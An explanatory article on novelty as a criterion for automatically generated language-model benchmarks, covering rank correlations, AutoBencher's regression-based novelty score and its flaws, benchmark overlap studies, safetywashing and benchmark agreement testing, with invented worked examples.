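# Novelty as a criterion for automatically built language model benchmarks

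## What a benchmark score is, and what novelty means here

The novelty of a new test for language models is the degree to which its ranking of the models differs from the ranking that existing tests predict. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Researchers compare them by their scores on benchmarks, which are shared sets of questions with a rule for marking the answers. People wrote most of the early benchmarks by hand. Language models can now write the questions too, cheaply enough that the people running them soon have more test sets than they need and must decide which to keep. One option is to prefer novel tests, because a test that ranks models in the expected order adds little to what older tests have shown.

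### Benchmarks and accuracy

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric, which a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. Before machine learning researchers used benchmarks, computer buyers ran the same program on several machines to find out which one suited their work.

GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, is a typical benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, uses it to separate what a benchmark is about from what it consists of. The phenomenon of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give a short answer to a word problem, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer only if it equals the reference answer. Exact match is by far the most common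 metric in the review, used at least in part by 81.3% of the benchmarks. Language models generated at least some of the material in 31.2% of the benchmarks.

A model's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly, so 150 right answers out of 200 give an accuracy of 0.75. Some writers count errors instead. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, uses the example of a test item that asks for the next number in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The answer 21 gets an error of 0, and any other answer gets an error of 1. The score is the average error over all items, which equals one minus the accuracy.

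A model's accuracy doesn't show which questions it missed, so two models with an accuracy of 0.75 may have missed entirely different ones. Accuracy is also an estimate, because the questions are only a sample of those that could be asked about the subject, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different result. Few benchmark builders take this into account. Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of the benchmarks they examined used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

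### From a table of scores to a rank correlation

The scores of many models on many datasets form a table. *Vygotsky Distance* (2024), a study of how similar benchmark tasks are to one another, writes this table as a matrix M with a row for each model and a column for each dataset, so the entry M<sub>ij</sub> is the score of model i on dataset j. Each column lists the accuracies of all the models on one dataset and is called that dataset's accuracy vector. The models in it are the model pool. Sorting the accuracy vector from highest to lowest ranks the models, and the dataset's novelty depends on how closely this ranking matches the one we would expect from the other datasets.

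Five invented models show how to measure the agreement. They have taken an old test and a new one:

| Model | Accuracy, old test | Rank | Accuracy, new test | Rank | Rank difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.80 | 2 | 0.55 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.70 | 3 | 0.30 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| D | 0.60 | 4 | 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0.50 | 5 | 0.40 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

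A rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how far two orderings of the same models agree. It is 1 if the orderings are identical and −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other; values near 0 mean that knowing one ordering is of little help in guessing the other. Spearman's coefficient, written ρ, is a common version. If no two models tie, it follows from the rank differences:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

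Here n is the number of models and Σd² is the sum of the last column, which is 6. With five models the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

Kendall's coefficient, the other common version, counts pairs. Five models make ten pairs. Eight pairs are in the same order on both tests and two are reversed (C with D, and C with E), so the coefficient is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The same data give 0.7 or 0.6 depending on the coefficient, so two reported rank correlations are hard to compare unless the reader knows which coefficient was used for each.

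ρ depends only on the order of the models. The new test is much harder than the old one, with an average accuracy of 0.47 against 0.70, but neither this difference nor the size of the gaps between models affects ρ. If model C had scored 0.51 on the new test instead of 0.30, it would have kept its third place and ρ would be 1. At 0.49 it would have fallen behind D, and ρ would be 0.9. On a test of 100 questions, those two scores differ by two correct answers. The disagreement in the table comes from model C, since the other four models are in the same order on both tests.

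### Three meanings of novelty

Papers on generated benchmarks apply the word "novel" to three different properties, and a dataset can have any one of them without the others.

Novelty often means that the questions are absent from the models' training data. Benchmark questions and answers circulate online and end up in the text on which developers train new models, a problem researchers call contamination. A model may then score well from memory. *CoEval* (2026), which presents a system for generating test questions for custom tasks, reports an experiment that deliberately trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorize 200 public questions from SciQ, a science test. On those questions it scored a perfect 1.00, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini at 0.845. On 100 new questions of the same kind, it scored 0.74 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.81.

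Some benchmarks try to avoid contamination by using new questions. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) mentions LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which collect recently released questions and programming problems, and AntiLeak-Bench, which builds its questions on new facts about the world. It also concludes from earlier work that a recent publication date does not prove a test is free of contamination. Generating the questions with a language model gives stronger assurance, but *CoEval* may overstate it by arguing that such questions "cannot have appeared" in earlier training data, since a model can repeat text it was trained on. To support its claim, *CoEval* compared 400 generated items with 491 items from five public benchmarks, looking for shared runs of 13 words or word fragments. This is a reasonable test for copying from those five benchmarks, but it provides little evidence about copying from other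 sources.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses "novel" to mean that models should not have memorized the generated problems, even if the source material was in their training data. It tested this by checking whether three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) could reconstruct parts of a problem that cannot be worked out from its content alone. The models succeeded far less often than they did with existing benchmarks. They still guessed some parts correctly, and the paper conjectures that patterns in certain problems help a model guess the next answer option.

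In other work, "novel" means unlike existing questions. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a system in which a language model repeatedly invents families of tasks and stores them in an archive. The system computes an embedding for each new family, which is a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings, and uses it to find the most similar families in the archive. It then asks a language model whether the new family is "interestingly new" compared with these, given factors such as the subject, the difficulty, the capability measured and whether the model under test succeeded. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses almost the same prompt and compares each new family with the three most similar ones.

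*InfoSynth* (2026) replaces this judgement with a formula. It treats the embeddings of the existing questions as draws from a probability distribution p, and those of the new questions as draws from another, q. It defines novelty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence D<sub>KL</sub>(q‖p), which is the average of log(q/p) over the new questions. The value is large if the new questions fall in regions where old ones are rare. Estimating it takes little compute because no model has to answer the questions, but for the same reason it gives no information about how models will perform. For example, questions on medieval law lie far from questions on organic chemistry, but five models might rank in the same order on both.

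*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) defines a dataset as novel if models rank on it in an order that earlier datasets do not predict, whatever the age or wording of its questions. Its novelty score is one minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and the accuracies predicted from existing datasets, known as the prior datasets. If the old test in the table above is the only prior dataset and the correlation is measured with Spearman's coefficient, the new test has a novelty of 0.3.

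Other researchers have since applied the idea to benchmarks built without AutoBencher. *GuessBench* (2025), an image-understanding benchmark, reports AutoBencher's scores for its own questions and for two older benchmarks, MathVista and HallusionBench, and finds its own questions the most novel. It measures novelty against two prior datasets, MMBench and AI2D. The result depends on those datasets and on the models in the pool, and the same questions could score low on novelty against other prior datasets. *The Facade of Truth* (2026), a study of how deceptive evidence misleads language models, calculates novelty differently. AutoBencher predicts accuracies from a weighted sum of earlier scores, which does not work when there are more benchmarks than models, so the study applies Spearman's coefficient directly to the model rankings on the new dataset and on existing ones.

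One dataset can also be novel in more than one sense, which makes the senses easy to confuse. *CoEval* used fresh science questions that reversed the order of the two models. Comparing this ranking directly with the one from the memorized test would make the questions look highly novel, even though they cover the same capability and only the old scores were wrong. An unexpected ranking is evidence that two tests disagree, but it takes further work to find out which of them is wrong, if either.

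### AutoBencher

AutoBencher is the main example of a system that searches for datasets with unexpected rankings. Xiang Lisa Li and five colleagues, a group based at Stanford University, released the paper on 11 July 2024. Its original subtitle, "Creating Salient, Novel, Difficult Datasets for Language Models", listed the properties they wanted in a benchmark. A salient topic is important enough to test, such as the Second World War rather than a random day in history, and a difficult dataset leaves room for future models to improve. The revised version of 28 February 2025, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), is subtitled "Towards Declarative Benchmark Construction" and emphasises the general method. "Declarative" means that the user defines a good benchmark in terms a computer can score, and a search then looks for one. A language model, GPT-4 in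 the experiments, proposes short dataset descriptions such as the name of a topic, generates questions and answers from them, and refines the descriptions to improve the scores. The revised abstract describes two separate goals for this method. For capabilities, it searches for salient, difficult datasets with novel patterns of performance; for safety, it searches for harmful requests that models fail to decline. Novelty is therefore one of several objectives a user could declare, and the search does not depend on it.

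### Constructs and validity

People use a model's accuracy on 200 math word problems mainly to judge how well it reasons. Reasoning is a construct, meaning a capability or trait that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the construct.

Correlations between tests are a traditional part of that evidence. Freiesleben traces their use to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations to other constructs. On their account, a test of reasoning is valid if its scores correlate with the scores of other tests as the network specifies. A search for novelty, however, rewards datasets on which an expected correlation fails. Model C's fall from third place to last may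 mean that the new test draws on an ability the old one missed. It may equally mean that the new test does not measure the ability it is named after. The rank correlation of 0.7 can't distinguish between these explanations.

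## Why most new benchmarks repeat old ones, and the case for novelty

New benchmarks seldom change which models rank best. *AutoBencher* gives the example of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and ARC, an older set of school science questions. Their rank correlation is 94%, so MMLU would have a novelty of only 0.06 if ARC were the only prior dataset.

Two studies from 2026 looked at many more benchmarks and found that one or two numbers per model account for most of the differences between models' scores. This overlap is the main reason to look for novel tests, but it is also a reason to be suspicious of them, because a test whose results differ from those of nearly all others may be faulty.

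### A table with two factors

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge, the use of software tools, safety and other areas. Only 2,604 of the table's 11,172 cells (23.3%) contain a score, because no developer runs every test. The table was approximately rank 2.

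The rank of a table, which has nothing to do with a model's place in an ordering, is the number of separate factors it takes to reproduce the table. Suppose we subtract each benchmark's average from its scores. In a rank-1 table, each model has one number g, each benchmark has one weight a, and every remaining score is the product a × g. If all the weights are positive, all benchmarks put the models in the same order. A rank-2 table has a second number h for each model and a second weight b for each benchmark:

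score − benchmark average ≈ a·g + b·h

A model with g = 2 and h = −1 scores 5 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = 7 points above average on a benchmark with weights 5 and 3. If the second weight were −3, the model would score 13 points above average. Models can therefore rank differently on different benchmarks, but only because the benchmarks weight the same two factors differently. Describing the whole table takes 2 × (84 + 133) = 434 factor values, plus the averages.

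In a table of exactly rank 2, two benchmarks with different mixes of g and h are enough to work out both values for every model. Any other column is a weighted sum of those two benchmarks' columns plus a constant. AutoBencher predicts accuracies with such a sum, so every further benchmark would have a novelty of 0. Real scores fit this pattern only approximately, and searching for novelty means looking for datasets that fit it badly.

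Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two kinds of evidence for using two factors. First, they hid some known scores and estimated them with different numbers of factors, and the error was lowest with two. Second, they measured how much of the variation among models the factors explained in parts of the table with no missing scores. For 42 models on four benchmarks, one factor explained 90.4% and two explained 97.6%. For 11 models on seven benchmarks, the figures were 78.2% and 91.2%.

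This result suggests that using two factors works best for predicting one published score from others, but it doesn't prove that models differ in only two abilities. More than three quarters of the table is empty, so there may be too little data to estimate a third factor even if one exists. The complete parts of the table are also small. One has only six models, and an analysis of six models can't find more than five factors after the averages are subtracted.

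The first factor is general capability. All 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign and similar size on it. The second factor separates programming and long documents from competition mathematics and web search. Two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rank above GPT-5.5 on this factor, so it doesn't order models by strength.

### How well a few scores predict the rest

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used this structure to build BenchPress, a program that fills in missing scores. Given a model's results on GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, it predicts the model's published scores with a median error of 3.93 points. This figure somewhat understates the error, because it counts the five known scores as predictions with no error, and the search for the best five used the same table. A stricter trial, with half of each model's scores hidden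 and only those counted, gave a median error of 4.6 points. That is still close, since repeating a test can move a score by 1 to 3 points and running it with different software can move it by more than 5.

Novelty depends on the order of the models, which is harder to predict than their approximate scores. BenchPress ordered 92.1% of pairs of models correctly when their true scores were at least five points apart, but 83.8% when near-ties were included. A pool of closely matched models will produce many reversals of the predicted order, which will raise a dataset's novelty whether or not they reflect a real difference in ability.

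Some benchmarks are much less predictable than others. For each one, Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the benchmark whose scores followed it most closely. The median correlation with this closest match was 0.97. These five had the weakest matches:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Closest match | Correlation (ignoring sign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (OLMES suite) | Safe behaviour | HumanEval (programming) | 0.62 |
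| MRCR v1 | Finding details in long conversations | SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.68 |
| HealthBench | Answers about health | GraphWalks (reasoning over long inputs) | 0.79 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 | Reading documents | GDPval (professional tasks) | 0.82 |
| ComplexFuncBench | Calling software functions | tau-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.85 |

The correlations here compare scores instead of ranks, so they are not directly comparable with Spearman's ρ. High correlations can also arise by chance when few models have scores on both benchmarks. GDPval and WideSearch, a test of web search, correlate at 0.99, but only five models, all strong, have scores on both. With five models, two unrelated sets of scores will have a correlation stronger than 0.88 about one time in twenty, and each benchmark could be matched with up to 132 others. The safety suite's weak best match is harder to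 explain by chance. It suggests that the suite measures something the other benchmarks miss, although a very noisy test would also lack a close match.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that a benchmark can still be useful even if its scores can be inferred. Running it may show where a model fails, whether the test questions were in its training data and how well it handles new kinds of data. Published results also influence what developers try to improve. BenchPress also assumes that a new model resembles some earlier one. Its predictions were less accurate for models with no close match in the table, so a fresh test would be most useful for those models.

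### Six benchmarks and fewer than two dimensions

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, summarise the overlap in a single number, effective dimensionality (ED). The calculation subtracts each test's average and divides the remaining variation among models into uncorrelated components. If σ<sub>i</sub>² is the amount of variation along component i, then:

ED = (Σσ<sub>i</sub>²)² / Σσ<sub>i</sub>⁴

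Six components with equal variation of 1 give 6²/6 = 6. If one component contains all the variation, ED is 1.

The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models by the company Hugging Face, combined six benchmarks. Across 4,576 models, they had an ED of 1.7. One component accounts for 75.6% of the variation, which by itself limits ED to less than 1/0.756², or about 1.75.

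Two of the six benchmarks, BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), were nearly interchangeable. Their rank correlation was 0.96 and stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in seven subgroups of models. Removing MMLU-Pro changed ED by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, changed it by 0.30, more than removing any other benchmark.

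Even so, a redundant benchmark can affect the details of a ranking. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro from the average, the leading model fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Two rankings of thousands of models can have a correlation of 0.96 and still order many closely ranked models differently.

Covering more subjects often doesn't reduce the overlap. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, from biology to economics, and the average rank correlation between them is 0.95. In BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, 100 tasks that used the same software library had an ED of about 18, and 100 tasks spread over seven libraries had an ED of about 19. When Sha and Zhao chose the 100 tasks with the most similar patterns of passes and failures across models, ED fell to about 10. They conclude that breadth comes from differences in the logical demands of the tasks. AutoBencher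 may have the same problem because it searches over topics, though its topics can be far narrower than an academic subject.

The amount of overlap also depends on the model pool. Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard by overall score and calculated ED for 500 models at a time. It was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle and rose to 2.52 among the strongest. The correlation between MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, was about 0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 in a selection of 188. Sha and Zhao attribute most of this reversal to the different mix of model sizes in the two groups. When a pool includes both very weak and very strong models, the strong ones do better at almost everything, so scores on most tests are positively correlated.

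### The argument for novelty

AutoBencher treats the high correlations between benchmarks as a reason to search for tests that break the pattern. It argues that a new benchmark will hardly change people's opinion of the models if they can already guess its results from older ones, while a result they could not have guessed may change it a great deal. Evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days, so it makes sense to spend a limited budget on tests with uncertain results. Some other systems have the opposite aim and look for the fewest questions that preserve a known ranking.

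This shows that a predictable test adds little information about how the models in the pool compare. The test can still be useful, because people often need to know more than how the models rank. For example, if a company wants a model that reads 99% of its invoices correctly, a test that ranks the models exactly as expected could still show that none of them is good enough.

An unexpected ranking can also be unimportant. *AutoBencher* discusses the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models do worse. In one of them, Memo Trap, the model has to give a famous quotation a different ending. Larger models have memorized the quotation better and are more likely to give the usual ending. The ranking is surprising, but few users need this ability, and *AutoBencher* describes such tasks as much less salient than tests of academic knowledge. The case for novelty therefore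 depends on a separate judgement about which topics matter.

### Safety tests that follow capability

This overlap can also mislead people about progress in AI safety. If scores on a safety test only track general capability, the test measures nothing separate, and a developer could train a larger model and present its higher score as a safety improvement. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) named this problem and tried to measure it.

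They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score by putting the models' results from 12 knowledge and reasoning benchmarks on a common scale and finding the direction along which the models differed most. This direction is the same kind of general factor as g above, and it explained 70.8% of the variation. They then calculated Spearman's correlation between the capability scores and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

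Two tests that researchers had used to measure alignment, or how well a model follows its operators' goals, correlated strongly with a combined capability score. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers in a conversation, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, but this comparison makes the alignment tests look slightly more tied to capability than they are, because a combined score usually correlates better with single tests than those tests do with each other. People can also be expected to prefer answers from more capable models.

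The models are now old, but the reasoning still applies. A high correlation means that a better score is not, by itself, evidence of work on safety. The improvement may still be real, since a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a safety test is good. For example, the OLMES safety suite correlated only weakly with other benchmarks in 2026. This fits the idea that some safety tests measure something separate, but the correlations can't show whether that something is safety.

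### Agreement as evidence of validity

Many benchmark builders present a new benchmark's similarity to older ones as a sign of quality. They compare models' results on the new test with results on a trusted one and treat a high correlation as evidence that both measure the same ability. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera et al., 2024) calls this benchmark agreement testing and describes it as the most common way to check whether a benchmark is valid. The reasoning is sensible, because if three established mathematics tests rank models in one order and a fourth ranks them in another, the fourth probably has a problem. Builders also want agreement when they make a shorter or cheaper version of an existing test.

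Builders who say that their benchmark tests a unique trait cite its low correlation with older ones as evidence. Perlitz and colleagues warn that the correlation may also be low because the benchmark doesn't measure what it should, or because its ranking of models is so unstable that a different sample of its own questions would change the order.

High agreement is also ambiguous. Perlitz and colleagues distinguish benchmarks that agree because they measure the same quality from benchmarks that agree because strong models are strong at many things. The BenchPress results make this distinction more important, because if all 133 benchmarks share one general factor, a new test of almost any ability will agree with the old ones to some extent. Even a test labelled as mathematics but made of history questions might pass a check for agreement. Agreement is therefore good evidence that a test isn't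 badly broken, but much weaker evidence that it measures the ability in its title.

The size of the correlation also depends on choices that builders often make arbitrarily. Perlitz and colleagues compared AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, with two benchmarks of similar abilities. Kendall's coefficient was 0.82 with Chatbot Arena and 0.57 with MT-Bench. The correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on the number of models. Agreement was lower among models of similar strength, whose order changes easily.

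They recommend using at least ten models, sampling them at random from the full range, and combining several trusted benchmarks into one reference. They also recommend judging a benchmark's agreement with the reference by how well other benchmarks agree with it, rather than by a fixed threshold. Together, these steps reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. Novelty is one minus a correlation, so it is subject to the same variation.

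### Diversity and unstable rankings

A further objection concerns combining tests that disagree. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a multi-task benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters, the models are candidates, and the overall ranking is the result. Diversity is how much the tasks disagree in their rankings of the models. It is 0 if the rankings are identical and close to 1 if they look random.

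Zhang and Hardt then ask how far the overall ranking can move after changes that should make no difference. One such change is to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This brings the models' scores closer together but, on average, leaves their order on that task intact. Two invented models that answer yes-or-no questions show the effect:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average | Task 2, half the answers random | New average |
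|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.750 | 0.55 | 0.725 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.760 | 0.61 | 0.705 |

Model A is better on task 1 and model B is better on task 2, before and after the change. But model B's lead on task 2 shrinks from 0.12 to 0.06, so model A moves ahead overall. If one model had been better on both tasks, it would have stayed in first place.

The same thing happened in seven real benchmarks that average their tasks' scores. Zhang and Hardt searched for the mixture of random answers that would disturb each ranking most. They measured the disturbance by the share of model pairs that changed order, and this share correlated with diversity at 0.96. In another eleven benchmarks, which combine rankings instead of scores, they added weaker models to see whether the order of the top ones would change. The correlation there was 0.61, which may be less reliable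 because they had to estimate missing scores.

An earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard was one of the most diverse benchmarks, with a diversity of 0.82. In the worst case, 54% of its model pairs changed order, compared with 11% for GLUE, a set of similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.16. These worst cases allowed up to about 99% of a task's answers to be random. When at least half the answers had to stay correct, the leaderboard's figure fell to 13%.

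Differences in both benchmarks and model pools may explain why Zhang and Hardt found a diversity of 0.82 in the leaderboard's first version, while Sha and Zhao found fewer than two effective dimensions in its second. Zhang and Hardt used only the top 100 models, while Sha and Zhao used all 4,576. Rankings tend to be similar across tests when models differ widely in ability, and to vary when models are close together.

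The trade-off is an argument against averaging tests that disagree. It doesn't apply to a novel test whose results are reported separately, because weights don't affect those results. Overlap also doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. When Sha and Zhao applied 10,000 sets of random weights to the leaderboard's six overlapping benchmarks, the top-ranked model changed in 38% of the trials.

Zhang and Hardt also included two artificial benchmarks as reference points. One repeated the same task 100 times, so it had no diversity and a perfectly stable ranking. The other gave every model random scores on every task, and it was the most diverse benchmark. A test that measures nothing can therefore look more original than any real one. The novelty score depends only on disagreement with older benchmarks, so ruling this out would require also checking that a novel dataset agrees with a second, independently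 written test of the same topic.

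## How the novelty score is computed, and what it rewards

To compute novelty, AutoBencher uses a linear regression to predict models' scores on a new dataset from their scores on prior datasets. This regression can give a perfectly reversed ranking a novelty of 0 and make random scores look partly predictable.

### The calculation

Let v be the accuracy vector of the new dataset, with one entry for each of M models, and let v<sub>1</sub> to v<sub>N</sub> be the accuracy vectors of N prior datasets. The regression predicts each model's new accuracy from a weighted sum of its earlier ones, plus a constant:

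v̂ = θ<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + … + θ<sub>N</sub>v<sub>N</sub> + b

The weights θ and the constant b are the values that make the sum of squared differences between v̂ and v as small as possible. *AutoBencher* then ranks the models by predicted accuracy and compares this ranking with the actual one:

novelty = 1 − rank correlation(v̂, v)

For the five invented models from the first section, with the old test as the only prior dataset, the best fit is 0.155 + 0.45 × old accuracy:

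| Model | Old test | New test | Predicted | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.560 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.515 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.470 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.425 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.380 | 5 | 4 |

The weight is positive, so the predicted order is the same as the order on the old test, and the novelty with Spearman's coefficient is still 0.3. With Kendall's coefficient it would be 0.4. The prediction for model C is off by 17 percentage points and the others by at most 8, but the final step uses only the ranks.

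*AutoBencher* prints b as a vector with a separate entry for each model, but b is presumably a single constant that all models share. With separate entries, the regression could set every weight to 0 and copy each model's actual accuracy into b, which would give every dataset a novelty of 0. The reported scores are well above 0.

### Reversed rankings

Suppose models A to E had scored 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 on the new test. This reverses their ranking on the old test. The regression fits these scores perfectly with a weight of −1 and a constant of 1.1, so the predicted ranking matches the actual one and the novelty is 0.

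This is odd because the first version of *AutoBencher* describes inverse-scaling tasks, on which larger models do worse, as novel. If such a task exactly reversed the models' ranking on a prior dataset, the formula would usually give it no novelty. A real inverse-scaling task would probably reverse the ranking only roughly and so score above 0, but that score would come entirely from the exceptions to the reversal.

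A novelty of 0 is defensible if novelty means that the new dataset contains an ordering the old ones lack, because anyone who knows that the order is reversed can read the new ranking off the old one. But a score of 0 fits less well with AutoBencher's own argument for novelty, that people learn most from results they could not have guessed. Nobody would have guessed this reversal from the old test alone, and the regression has a minus sign only because it is fitted to the new results.

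Forbidding negative weights would not solve the problem. The best remaining weight for the reversed test would be 0, so every model would get the same predicted accuracy, leaving no ranking to compare.

With several prior datasets, negative weights can do more than turn a ranking around. In this example, two prior datasets put five models in the same order and differ by at most three percentage points for any model:

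| Model | Prior dataset 1 | Prior dataset 2 | Difference | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.81 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

The new ranking is C, A, E, B, D. Its novelty is 0, even though its Spearman correlation with each prior dataset is only 0.3 and most people would call it surprising. Each new accuracy equals 0.5 plus ten times the difference between the two prior accuracies, so a regression with weights of 10 and −10 predicts the new scores exactly. Differences of one to three points between two tests are often accidental, so the regression may be predicting the new ranking from noise in the old scores.

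### Why random scores look predictable

The problem in the last example is overfitting. A regression with enough prior datasets can reproduce almost any accuracy vector, including a random one, if it predicts the same scores that were used to choose its weights. This is called an in-sample fit.

The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the new accuracies that the predictions account for. Its expected value for random scores follows from counting. With 17 models, the differences between each accuracy and the average always add up to 0, so 16 of them determine the last one. The scores can therefore vary in 16 independent directions. Each prior dataset allows the regression to match one more direction exactly, provided that it is not a combination of the others. If the new scores have nothing to do with the old ones, their variation is spread evenly over the directions on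 average, and the regression captures N of the 16 shares. In general:

expected R² = N / (M − 1)

The experiments in *AutoBencher* used 17 models, with four prior datasets for some subjects and seven for others. The expected R² of random scores is thus 4/16 = 0.25 or 7/16 ≈ 0.44. In an in-sample fit, the correlation between predicted and actual scores is the square root of R², so unrelated scores still appear to be moderately predictable. The table gives averages for 17 models whose new scores are random draws from a normal distribution:

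| Prior datasets | Expected R² | Average correlation of predicted and actual scores | One minus this correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last column approximates the novelty of random scores under Spearman's coefficient. Kendall's coefficient is usually smaller for the same data, and would give a novelty of roughly 0.7 with four prior datasets and 0.55 with seven.

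If AutoBencher's fit is in-sample, two of its novelty scores are comparable only if they were computed with the same number of models and the same number of prior datasets. A score of 0.35 would be typical of random results with seven prior datasets, but with only one it would suggest some real overlap with older tests. No score is high enough to reliably show that a dataset is more novel than noise. Random results score near the top of the range for any given number of prior datasets, because a dataset that shares something with the older ones is easier to predict than random results are.

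### Held-out predictions

The standard remedy for overfitting is to leave out one model, choose the weights using the others, and predict the score of the model left out. Repeating this for every model gives a full set of held-out predictions. In the first five-model example they are very different from the in-sample ones:

| Model | Actual | In-sample prediction | Held-out prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
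| A | 0.60 | 0.560 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.515 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.470 | 0.513 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.425 | 0.393 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.380 | 0.350 |

Model C now has the highest predicted accuracy and the lowest actual accuracy. Spearman's coefficient drops from 0.7 to −0.05, and the novelty score rises from 0.3 to 1.05. Five models are too few for a stable regression, so the change would normally be smaller in a larger pool. Still, a novelty score is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of prediction it used.

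Held-out predictions have their own bias, which can inflate the novelty score. If the prior datasets are useless and the regression ignores them, the best guess for each missing model is the average of the others. That average is lowest when the strongest model is missing, because its high score is excluded, and highest when the weakest is missing. The predicted ranking is therefore the exact reverse of the actual one, and the novelty is 2. The effect is weaker when the prior datasets also influence the predictions, but it can still push scores above 1, which would otherwise suggest that the tests actively disagree.

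*AutoBencher* does not state whether its predictions are held out or which rank correlation it uses, and its published figures do not settle either point. It lists the predicted and actual ranks of the models for three subjects, which makes it possible to recalculate the novelty:

| | History | Economics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported novelty | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Recalculated with Spearman's coefficient | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
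| Recalculated with Kendall's coefficient | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

Kendall's coefficient is close to the reported values for history and science but far from the one for economics, while Spearman's is close only for economics. Perhaps the listed ranks come from a different run than the reported scores. The gap between the reported and recalculated values is as large as 0.23, while the reported values for the three subjects differ by only 0.04.

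The mathematics result is much easier to explain if the predictions were held out. AutoBencher reports a novelty of 0.84 for mathematics, with seven prior datasets, which implies a rank correlation of 0.16. With an in-sample fit, random scores would produce an ordinary correlation that low only about once in 10,000 attempts, and scores that had anything in common with the prior datasets would do so even less often. This isn't proof, because a few extreme accuracies can make a rank correlation much lower than the ordinary correlation for the same data.

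### The model pool and the prior datasets

Small changes to the model pool can greatly change a novelty score. In the first example, removing model C lowers the novelty from 0.3 to 0. Adding models can have nearly the same effect. If five much weaker models joined the pool and took places six to ten in the same order on both tests, the sum of squared rank differences would still be 6, but with ten models Spearman's coefficient would be 1 − 36/990 ≈ 0.96. The novelty would fall to 0.04, even though the questions and the original five models' answers stayed the same.

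Someone could therefore raise a benchmark's novelty score by choosing a pool of closely matched models, or make a rival's benchmark look redundant by adding a few very weak ones. Most people would not do this deliberately, but budget and model availability often influence which models are in the pool, and so affect the score in the same way.

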